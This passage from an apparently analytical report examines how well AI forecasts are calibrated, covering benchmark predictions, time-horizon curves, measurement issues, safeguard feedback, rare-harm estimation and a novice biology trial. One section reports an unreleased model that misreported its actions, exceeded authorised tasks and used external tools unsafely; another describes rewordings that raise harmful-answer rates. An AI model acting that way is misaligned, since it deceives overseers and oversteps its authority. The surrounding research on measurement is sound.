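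Without MATH, the slope is 0.73 with a standard error of 0.26, which is consistent with a slope of 1. The eight scores therefore can't establish inflation, and they aren't fully independent because they come from only two groups of forecasters and two deadlines. The level bias is also uncertain, with a standard error of 5.2 points, although six of the eight forecasts were too low.

The eight may not belong on one scale, either. A gain from 7% to 17% may take one new technique, while a gain from 85% to 95% may require solving the hardest or most badly written problems in the set.

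The predictions were informative, since the survey medians had a typical error (root mean square) of 12 points on the four AI Digest benchmarks in the calculation, while a forecast of no change would have had an error of 35. A no-change forecast is much harder to beat on slower-moving questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity. Individual participants did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than the individuals were, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

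A bad starting figure can produce an error that looks like bad judgement, as it did in the revenue forecast. The survey gave participants a figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' combined annualised revenue, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have meant $21.8 billion from the correct starting point. The old figure therefore explains about half of the error in ratio terms. The rest arose because revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold in a year, which few participants had expected.

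### Putting different questions on one scale

Forecasts stated as probability distributions can be checked together even when they are in percentages, dollars and hours, which a regression can't sensibly combine. The check uses the percentile of the forecaster's distribution at which each outcome fell. If she is calibrated, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If most of them are high, her forecasts were too low, and if too many lie at both ends, her ranges were too narrow. This gives evidence of level bias and misplaced certainty, but not a calibration slope.

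In July 2022, Steinhardt forecast AI scores on two benchmarks for June 2023. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th, so neither surprised him. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU that July was 72.5%, and the actual score was far above Hypermind's forecast range. Steinhardt acknowledges that two questions are very few.

The 2022 tournament also included AI benchmarks. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened.

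| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are the probabilities assigned to a result at least as high, or at least as early, as the actual one, they should average about 50% for a calibrated forecaster. The experts averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. On four independent questions, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or lower about one time in a thousand.

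The Olympiad question should probably be left out, because it asked for a year and has an answer only because the event happened early. The three benchmark questions asked for scores on a fixed date. On those, chance would produce an average as low as the superforecasters' about 1% of the time and as low as the experts' about 12% of the time. This is good evidence of level bias for the superforecasters and weak evidence for the experts. The evidence is weaker for both groups because the same language models raised all three scores.

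The same people erred in the opposite direction on climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes. A general reluctance to predict change would not explain both errors.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias in forecasts on 69 resolved questions about AI. The outcomes were spread about as evenly across the forecast percentiles as they should be, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers published. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' market values. Prieto doubts that every measure was relevant. For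 example, the supercomputer ranking used in some questions mostly covers machines that do not train AI. When forecasts were too high, they were often far too high, with more outcomes below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

AI Digest's participants showed a similar division in 2025. They were close on most benchmarks, but expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Revenue grew faster than they expected, which was the exception to Prieto's pattern.

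Some participants also gave ranges that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the actual score, compared with 58% for revenue. But all the ranges for a benchmark are checked against the same score, so the 81% figure is based on five tests rather than several hundred.

Prieto reports one calibration slope, from an earlier, smaller tournament in 2019 and 2020 with 23 resolved yes-or-no questions. He gives its inverse as 0.483, with a 95% interval from 0.145 to 1.001, so the slope on the log-odds scale is 1 / 0.483 = 2.07, with an interval from 1.0 to 6.9. With a slope of 2.07 and an intercept of zero, events given a 70% chance would happen about 85% of the time. Prieto calls this very weak evidence of underconfidence, which seems right because the interval just includes 1 and extends to implausible values.

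Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two has also been little help in judging whose long-range views to trust. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk.

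### Progress as a share of the prediction

The AI Futures Project graded its scenario *AI 2027* by comparing the actual pace of AI progress with the pace the scenario predicted. It estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later put the figure closer to 75%. Such a percentage is easy to understand, but different ways of calculating it can give quite different results.

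One possibility is to divide the actual gain by the predicted gain for each measure and average the results. Another is to divide the total actual gain by the total predicted gain. A third is to fit a line that must pass through zero, which has the slope

b₀ = Σ(x × y) / Σx²

where x is a predicted gain and y the actual one. This is an average of the separate ratios in which each ratio has a weight of x², so the measures that the forecaster expected to change most have the greatest influence.

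Four of AI Digest's benchmarks show how much the method matters. Gains are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Actual / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 16.3 | 9.2 | 0.56 |
| Cybench | 35% | 27 | 47 | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 35.5 | 48.1 | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 16 | 16.7 | 1.04 |

Progress was 18%, 28% or 35% faster than predicted, depending on the formula. The average ratio of actual to predicted progress is 1.18, the ratio of the totals is 121.0 / 94.8 = 1.28, and the slope of the line through zero is 3,394 / 2,511 = 1.35.

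An ordinary regression with an intercept on the same gains gives a slope of 1.99, which would mean the forecasters predicted too little difference between benchmarks. For the scores themselves, however, the slope across these four benchmarks is 0.80. Neither estimate deserves any weight. The survey first listed lower starting scores for SWE-bench Verified (55%) and FrontierMath (2%), and updated them after OpenAI announced its o3 model. With the older starting scores, the slope for the gains is −0.42.

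Progress at 65% of the predicted pace doesn't imply a calibration slope of 0.65. Suppose a forecaster predicts gains of 10, 20 and 30 points on three benchmarks. If the actual gains are 6.5, 13 and 19.5, the total is 65% of the prediction and the ordinary slope is also 0.65. If every benchmark gains 13 points, the total is still 65% of the prediction, but the slope is 0 because the actual gains don't vary with the predicted ones.

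How progress compares with a forecast also depends on the scale. If a forecaster predicts that a time horizon will double three times in a year and it doubles twice, progress measured in doublings was 67% of the prediction. In hours, the horizon grew fourfold instead of eightfold, so the gain was 3/7, or 43%, of the prediction. It makes sense to measure pace in doublings or elapsed time for quantities that grow by a constant percentage, and in percentage points for test scores that are far from 0% and 100%.

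Someone who uses the ratio to correct a date has to assume the pace will stay the same. At 65% of the predicted pace, an event forecast for two years after the start would happen after 3.1 years, and at 75% it would happen after 2.7 years.

### Two curves through the same points

METR's researchers found that the 50% time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On a log scale, a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in horizons. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to METR's data for 15 models. Growth on such a curve is fastest at its inflection point and then slows towards a ceiling. They estimated that the inflection point had passed on June 6, 2025.

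The two curves are nearly identical at first. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 1 has the formula

σ(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x)

When x is −3, the logistic function σ(x) is 0.047 and the exponential e^x is 0.050. At the inflection point, where x is 0, they are 0.5 and 1. When x is 2, they are 0.88 and 7.4. Models released near or after the inflection point therefore provide most of the information about which curve is right, and there were only a handful of those.

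The sigmoid fitted the past data with a much lower mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340, but this comparison favours the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid to minimise the squared error in the horizons themselves, while METR fitted the exponential to the logarithm of the horizons. Without logarithms, the newest models dominate the fit because their horizons are the longest. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters and the exponential only two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are not directly comparable, and say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

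Their other model supports the same point. It multiplies the ability of a basic language model by the gain from training it to reason, modeling each as a sigmoid. Fitted to METR's data, it puts the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning on June 6, 2026, a year after the single curve's inflection point. They also prove that a product of several sigmoids, one starting after another, can keep growing rapidly until the last of them levels off. So whether growth continues depends on whether someone finds another technique as productive as reasoning, and that can't be predicted from past horizons.

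Later measurements were higher than either simple curve predicted. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 214 minutes on the task suite that METR introduced in January 2026. A sigmoid can at most double after its inflection point, so one with its inflection point near GPT-5 would level off at about seven hours or less. An exponential that started at GPT-5's horizon and doubled every seven months would also have reached about seven hours by March 2026. That month, METR evaluated a preview of Claude Mythos and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more.

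The plateau had not arrived when the single sigmoid implied it would, and growth was faster than a seven-month doubling time. These results count against both curves as fitted, but they do not show that growth is exponential at some faster rate. They also do not test the second model, in which reasoning was still speeding up in March.

### Which score counts as the outcome

A forecast of a benchmark score is less precise than it sounds because the score depends on more than the model. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists the benchmark version, the instructions and software used with the model, the computing budget, the grader and the test date as other factors. Changing any of them can change the score even if the model stays the same.

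A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It controls what the model sees, which tools it has and how it keeps track of earlier steps. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A forecast of 80% that didn't name a harness would be about 17 points too high against the first score or 20 points too low against the second. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models, but a forecaster interested in what the model can do with good software might reasonably choose the higher one.

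The choice of evaluator also affects the measured gain. In AI Digest's survey, the starting score for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI. Epoch's best score for o3 was 18.7%. The gain over the year was therefore about 17 points using the survey's mix of evaluators, or 22 using only Epoch's scores.

The final RE-Bench score of 1.13, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved on five of the seven tasks, was close to the forecast of 1.1. Epoch AI notes that two other leading models weren't tested and might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

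Benchmarks also change after people make their forecasts. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the instructions after that. A tenth of the tasks also depend on live websites. The accepted outcome for 2025 rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI wrote its review. This moved the level bias for the four benchmarks above from −5.0 to −6.6 points. A new set of tasks changes the quantity being forecast, whereas a revision to economic data changes the estimate of a fixed past quantity.

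METR measured seven models on both its old and new task suites, so one can estimate how changing the suite affects a calibration slope for time horizons. Costa regressed the new horizons on the old ones, on a log scale, and found a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). A model with twice the horizon of another on the old suite therefore had about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one.

Suppose someone's forecasts were calibrated for the old suite, but an evaluator checks them against the new one. As long as the scatter in Costa's regression is unrelated to the forecasts, their slope becomes

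1.206 × 1 = 1.206

and they look too timid. The estimated growth rate changes by the same factor, so a doubling time of seven months on the old suite would be about 5.8 months on the new one. Seven models are too few to settle the size of the effect, and the slope ranges from 1.13 to 1.28 when Costa leaves out one model at a time. By his estimate, detecting a 10% difference between two suites would take about 31 models tested on both.

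He also compared MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models. The slope was 1.31 for percentage scores, 0.98 for log-odds and 1.98 for logarithms, so whether the new test spreads models further apart depends on the scale. A forecaster who carries predictions over from an old benchmark to a new one should say which scale she used.

Some forecasts can never be scored. Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable. Metaculus has annulled the forecast for FrontierMath's hardest tier in *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, a set of forecasts for September 2026. Similarly, AI Digest could not score one of its questions because OpenAI stopped rating its models' persuasiveness.

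The survey's other questions about OpenAI's risk ratings did resolve. The median participant gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three rose. If the three outcomes were independent, the forecasts imply a 12% chance of this result, so it is weak evidence of level bias.

Loose wording, like a missing outcome, can leave a prediction without a clear score. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits an earlier prediction that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, where several systems earned perfect scores. Another prediction was that AI would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading journal of mathematics or theoretical computer science. By mid-2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but some people doubted that the agents could explain the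 work well enough to write the papers alone. That prediction was left as ambiguous.

Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. By his measure of concentration, the collection is about as diverse as one drawn equally from 1.85 sources. If METR's tasks favour some kind of skill, that bias will affect all 52 results, and collecting more results from the programme would not reveal it.

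### Scores near a ceiling

A percentage score can't exceed 100%, which can make a level bias look like a wrong slope. Suppose forecasts of 60%, 80% and 95% are followed by scores of 90%, 95% and 98%. All three forecasts were too low, but by 30, 15 and 3 points, so the calibration slope is only 0.23. Much of the slope's distance from 1 comes from the upper limit, since a 95% forecast can be at most 5 points too low, and not from the forecaster exaggerating the differences between benchmarks. On the log-odds scale, which has no upper limit, the slope is 0.66.

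The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100% and hard to know in advance. By Epoch AI's count, the models it has run on SWE-bench Verified have together solved 87% of the problems at least once. The median forecast for a single model was 88%, about the same as that combined total. Some participants expected scores to climb quickly after passing the middle of the range, as they had on other benchmarks, but the best model reached only 80.9%. On RE-Bench, a few people predicted scores above 1.82, the highest average possible under the benchmark's own estimates.

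Forecasts provide little information about calibration when benchmark scores are close to the maximum. Metaculus forecast a score of 91% for September 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, so the actual score could be at most 9 points higher. A forecaster could predict the error rate instead, since a rise from 90% to 95% halves the errors and a rise from 95% to 97.5% halves them again. Time horizons have no fixed upper limit in principle, but METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because its suite has too few tasks of that length.

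## When acting on a prediction changes or hides its outcome

A forecast of a benchmark score is unlikely to change the score. But a developer that predicts its new chatbot will often misbehave may add safeguards before release. The measured rate of misbehavior will then be lower than the forecast, even if the forecast was right about the model without them. If the developer cancels the release instead, there will be no rate to measure.

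### Correct forecasts that look inflated

Suppose a developer correctly forecasts the rates of five misbehaviours per 100,000 replies, then adds safeguards that halve every rate of 40 or more.

| Forecast without safeguards | Safeguard added | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10 |
| 20 | No | 20 |
| 40 | Yes | 20 |
| 80 | Yes | 40 |
| 160 | Yes | 80 |

The forecasts are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 doublings above 10, and the measured rates are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 doublings above 10. The log-scale slope is therefore 7/10 = 0.70, and the typical forecast looks about 1.5 times too high. An evaluator who didn't know about the safeguards would conclude that the forecaster had exaggerated the differences between behaviours.

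The distortion depends on which problems the developer fixes. If the developer had halved all five rates, the slope would still be 1, but the forecasts would look too high. If it had halved only the two lowest rates, perhaps because they were easiest to fix, the slope would be 1.30, which would look like deflation.

Recalibrating with the slope of 0.70 could do harm. The fitted line would lower the next forecast of 40 to about 26, which is below the level at which the developer acts. The developer would then add no safeguard, and users would experience the full rate of 40.

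Even if the forecaster tries to predict the rate after safeguards, sometimes no number she announces can be right. For the behaviour with a rate of 40, the developer halves the rate to 20 if she announces 40, but does nothing if she announces 20, so the rate stays at 40. For the behaviour with a rate of 80, she can correctly announce 40, because the developer will then halve 80 to 40.

### Why the best forecast can be biased

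Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2024), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, recall that the economist Oskar Morgenstern speculated in 1928 that public forecasts of social events would always defeat themselves in this way. Two papers in 1954 proved him wrong by showing that a forecast can take people's reaction into account and still come true, but they assumed that the forecaster knew exactly what the reaction would be. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu ask what happens when the forecaster is unsure.

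In their model, a forecaster observes the state of the economy, and a decision maker, who sees only the forecast, tries to steer the outcome towards a target:

outcome = state + action + chance

In the simplest version, her action is

action = x × (target − forecast)

The state is what the outcome would be on average if she did nothing, and x is the strength of her response. The forecaster knows the mean and variance of x, but not its value on this occasion. He wants only to minimise his expected squared error, so he has no reason to prefer errors in one direction.

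Suppose a central bank has an inflation target of 2%, and inflation will reach 6% if the bank does nothing. If the bank always lowers inflation by one point for each point the forecast is above target, the best forecast is 4%. The bank responds to that forecast by lowering inflation by 2 points, and the forecast comes true.

Now suppose x is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. After a forecast of 4%, inflation will be either 5% or 3%, so the forecast is still right on average, with an expected squared error of 1. After a forecast of 3.88%, inflation will be either 5.06% or 3.18%, and the expected squared error falls to 0.94. The lower forecast is 0.24 points too low on average, but its expected squared error is smaller because it leads to a weaker response, which makes the outcome less variable.

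If μ is the average of x and V is its variance, regressing outcomes on the best forecasts gives

slope = 1 + V / (1 + μ)

intercept = −target × V / (1 + μ)

In the example, the slope is 1.125 and the intercept is −0.25. The forecasts are too low when inflation is heading above the target and too high when it is heading below it. If V is zero, the slope is 1 and the bias disappears, so the distortion requires both feedback and uncertainty about the response.

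A more sophisticated decision maker infers the state from the forecast and responds to the state. If she offsets the whole deviation from her target on average, the outcome averages the target whatever the forecast was, so the slope is 0. Small differences in her behaviour then change the slope a great deal. With μ = 0.98 and V = 0.1, the slope is 1.05 under the simple rule and −0.22 with the sophisticated decision maker.

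Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu compare this with inflation forecasts by staff at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. For forecasts four quarters ahead, measured over ten-year windows, the slope was around 1 from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s. It was clearly negative by the mid-2000s, then close to zero until the data end in 2016. The model can produce such a pattern, but Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu do not claim that feedback is the only cause. They have not estimated how strongly or predictably the Federal Reserve responded. The staff also start from an assumed path for interest rates, so their forecasts may partly describe a policy that the bank did not follow.

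### Separating the forecast from the response

The simplest remedy is to state which safeguards a forecast assumes. If the developer releases the model with different ones, an evaluator will know that the measured rate does not test that forecast.

Making two forecasts, one with the planned safeguards and one without, is better still. In the example above, the forecasts with safeguards would be 10, 20, 20, 40 and 80, and regressing the measured rates on them would give a slope of 1. The forecasts without safeguards can be checked only for the two behaviours the developer left alone, which are too few to estimate the slope reliably.

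To check the other three, the developer could leave a safeguard off for a small, randomly chosen group of users. If a behaviour occurs in 40 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 40,000 replies would contain about 16 incidents, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 25%. The safeguard would have prevented about eight of them. Allowing those eight may be acceptable if the chatbot is asking for needless confirmation, but not if it is helping someone build a weapon. For dangerous behaviours, the developer could use deployment simulation to run the model on the same conversations with and without the safeguard, although this yields another prediction rather than an outcome.

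### Models that are never released

Williams and colleagues note that simulated rates can inform the decision to release a model. But if the predicted rates are bad enough to stop the release, there will be no post-release outcomes to test the prediction against.

OpenAI made such a decision in September 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company had planned to release the model in October but found it more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. The model sometimes misreported its actions and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used external tools when this was unsafe. Without a release, nobody can measure how often the model would have done these things in ordinary use.

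Whether withholding models biases the calibration slope depends on what information the developer used to choose them. Suppose the developer has six models, two with a forecast rate of 10, two with 20 and two with 30. In each pair, one model's true rate is 5 above the forecast and the other's is 5 below, so the forecasts are calibrated.

| Models withheld | Pairs left | Slope | Level bias |
|---|---|---|---|
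| None | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Both with a forecast of 30 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The one with a true rate of 35, identified by further tests | 5 | 0.79 | +1 |

Withholding both models with a forecast of 30 leaves the slope at 1, but it narrows the range of forecasts and doubles the standard error. Withholding only the model with a true rate of 35 biases the slope, because that decision depends on something the further tests revealed and the forecast had missed. The remaining model with a forecast of 30 has a true rate of 25, so the forecaster seems to have exaggerated the differences between models and been too pessimistic.

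A developer can avoid this bias by recording a final forecast after the last test but before deciding whether to release the model. If the further tests had led the forecaster to lower one of the two forecasts of 30 to 25 and raise the other to 35, withholding the model at 35 would have left five calibrated forecasts.

According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not identify. If OpenAI had forecast production rates without using those evaluations, leaving the model out of the comparison would tend to make its forecasts look too pessimistic. If the forecasts already used them, leaving the model out would mainly lose information. The loss could still be large, because withholding one model removes all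 its forecast-outcome pairs, which would be 20 under the scheme OpenAI used for GPT-5.4. Retraining the model and releasing it later would not recover those pairs, because the measured rates would belong to a different model.

### Harms too rare to count

Some harms are so rare that even a released model may yield no incidents to count. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no incidents in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

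p ≈ 3/n

which is the 95% upper bound on the rate. After 100,000 replies without an incident, the rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000. In a service that gives a billion replies a day, that would allow 30,000 incidents a day. The bound also assumes that the grader catches every incident. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

A record without incidents does little to distinguish between forecasts of very low rates. If one forecaster predicts an incident in 1 of every 10 million replies and another predicts 1 in 100 million, a million replies without an incident has a probability of 90% under the first forecast and 99% under the second.

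Researchers can learn more by asking a model the same question many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, that answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. A request that a model refuses in a test may therefore still succeed occasionally in real use.

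At scale, "occasionally" can mean every day. With a million requests a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each, there will be one harmful answer a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. (Angell and colleagues approximate this chance by multiplying the two numbers, which gives 100%, but the approximation works only when the product is small.)

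Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict what will happen when a model receives many more requests than its developer tested. For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour. They then take the ten requests with the highest probabilities and fit a straight line relating

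−log(−log p)

to the logarithm of the share of requests with a probability of at least p. Extending the line gives the probability to expect for a one-in-100,000 request, even if the test included only 1,000.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁹, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the riskiest 1 in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 470.

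To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among another 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. But the average error on the log scale was a factor of about 50, so some predictions must have been very far off. The method's predictions were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the same transformed probabilities. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they can give a developer a false sense of safety.

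Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes a lot of computation. In a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

The "deployments" in these tests were held-out requests from the same source as the test requests, and at most about a thousand times as numerous. Jones and colleagues did not check predictions against real use, where people ask about different things and adapt requests to get around refusals. The study therefore supports extrapolating from a small sample to a larger one of the same kind, but not assuming that test requests resemble real ones.

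Angell and colleagues estimate the probabilities by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weighting each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original is a thousand times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's probability of a harmful answer is 0.2 × 0.001, or 2 in 10,000. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting harmful answers from the original model, but it requires access to the model's internal workings.

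They also found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. When they asked the model Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the probability was less than one in a million. For the most effective of 25 rewordings, it was 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor forecast for the same request worded differently.

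Estimates for many wordings can still predict the risk across a large set. If a share s of requests has a probability of harm above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With s = 1% and n = 100, this is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated s from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, and the formula closely matched the results for the other 70%. But they split the set at random, so many of the "new" requests were probably rewordings of requests used for the estimate, which made the test easier than one on new topics would be.

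### Verdicts without numbers

Developers' safety frameworks mostly deal with severe harms like these, and developers usually state their conclusions as levels. Mint reports that in September 2026 OpenAI judged that its released model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools and access it could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to attack well-protected systems without human help.

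Such a verdict may be correct and useful, but it has no calibration slope because it does not predict a quantity. If someone codes "High" as 1 and "Critical" as 2 and regresses the number of later cyberattacks on the codes, the slope is the difference in average attacks between the two levels. Coding "Critical" as 10 would make the slope one ninth as large, and a slope of 1 would not indicate calibration under either coding. A verdict of "not reached" is even less specific, since it covers everything from no danger to just below the threshold. Feedback makes verdicts harder still to check, because a developer that declares a model dangerous will usually restrict it, so a correct verdict may itself lead to fewer attacks.

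A developer could make its verdict testable by predicting a measurable consequence, for example that no more than 10% of novices with access to the model will complete a given set of laboratory tasks. Researchers could check this in a controlled trial even if the developer never releases the model, and they could switch off the model's safeguards to measure what it can do without them.

### The novice laboratory trial

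Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial for the nonprofit Active Site. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

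Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used to carry genes into cells. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

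| Outcome | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Participants with language models succeeded at all three tasks 0.79 times as often as those without them, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). A later analysis of all five tasks combined estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). Participants with language models also got further on average, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

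The trial therefore gives no good evidence that these models helped novices complete the whole sequence, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit. The result may also understate how much the models could help more skilled users, since 40% of the participants with access never uploaded an image for help. The models tested are now more than a year old.

Forecasters predicted the result before it was known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the Forecasting Research Institute. Active Site first contacted the institute in August 2025, after the trial had begun, so none of the forecasts predate it. Hong and colleagues had also made their own assumptions when they chose the size of the trial.

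| Source | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Trial planners' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Median virologist | 40% | 30% |
| Median superforecaster | 16% | 8% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| **Actual result** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The internet-only forecast of 12% could have been right. If it were, five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time. But if the true rate with language models were 27%, as forecast, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. The overall median forecasts imply a benefit of 15 percentage points, while the trial's result is compatible with a difference of roughly −9 to +6 points. The trial therefore shows that the typical forecast was too high, though it was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

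This is good evidence of level bias on one question, but it cannot provide a useful slope. A line through the two median forecasts and their outcomes has a slope of −0.09, which depends on nine successful participants in a single trial. Estimating a calibration slope would take many trials with different models or tasks, and each is slow and expensive. According to a post from METR (2026) by one of the trial's senior authors, this trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so he proposes running trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers use for each release.

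Parry and colleagues also asked how the trial's result should affect forecasts of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3% if a repeat of the trial found that 5% of novices with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These forecasts connect a laboratory result to real-world harm, but there will probably be no outbreak whichever of them is right.

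The forecasts for future trials are easier to test. After learning the 2025 result, the median participant predicted that 7% of novices with language models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. But each trial would need about 800 people in its language-model group, ten times as many as in 2025, to reliably distinguish a true success rate of 7% from one of 11%.
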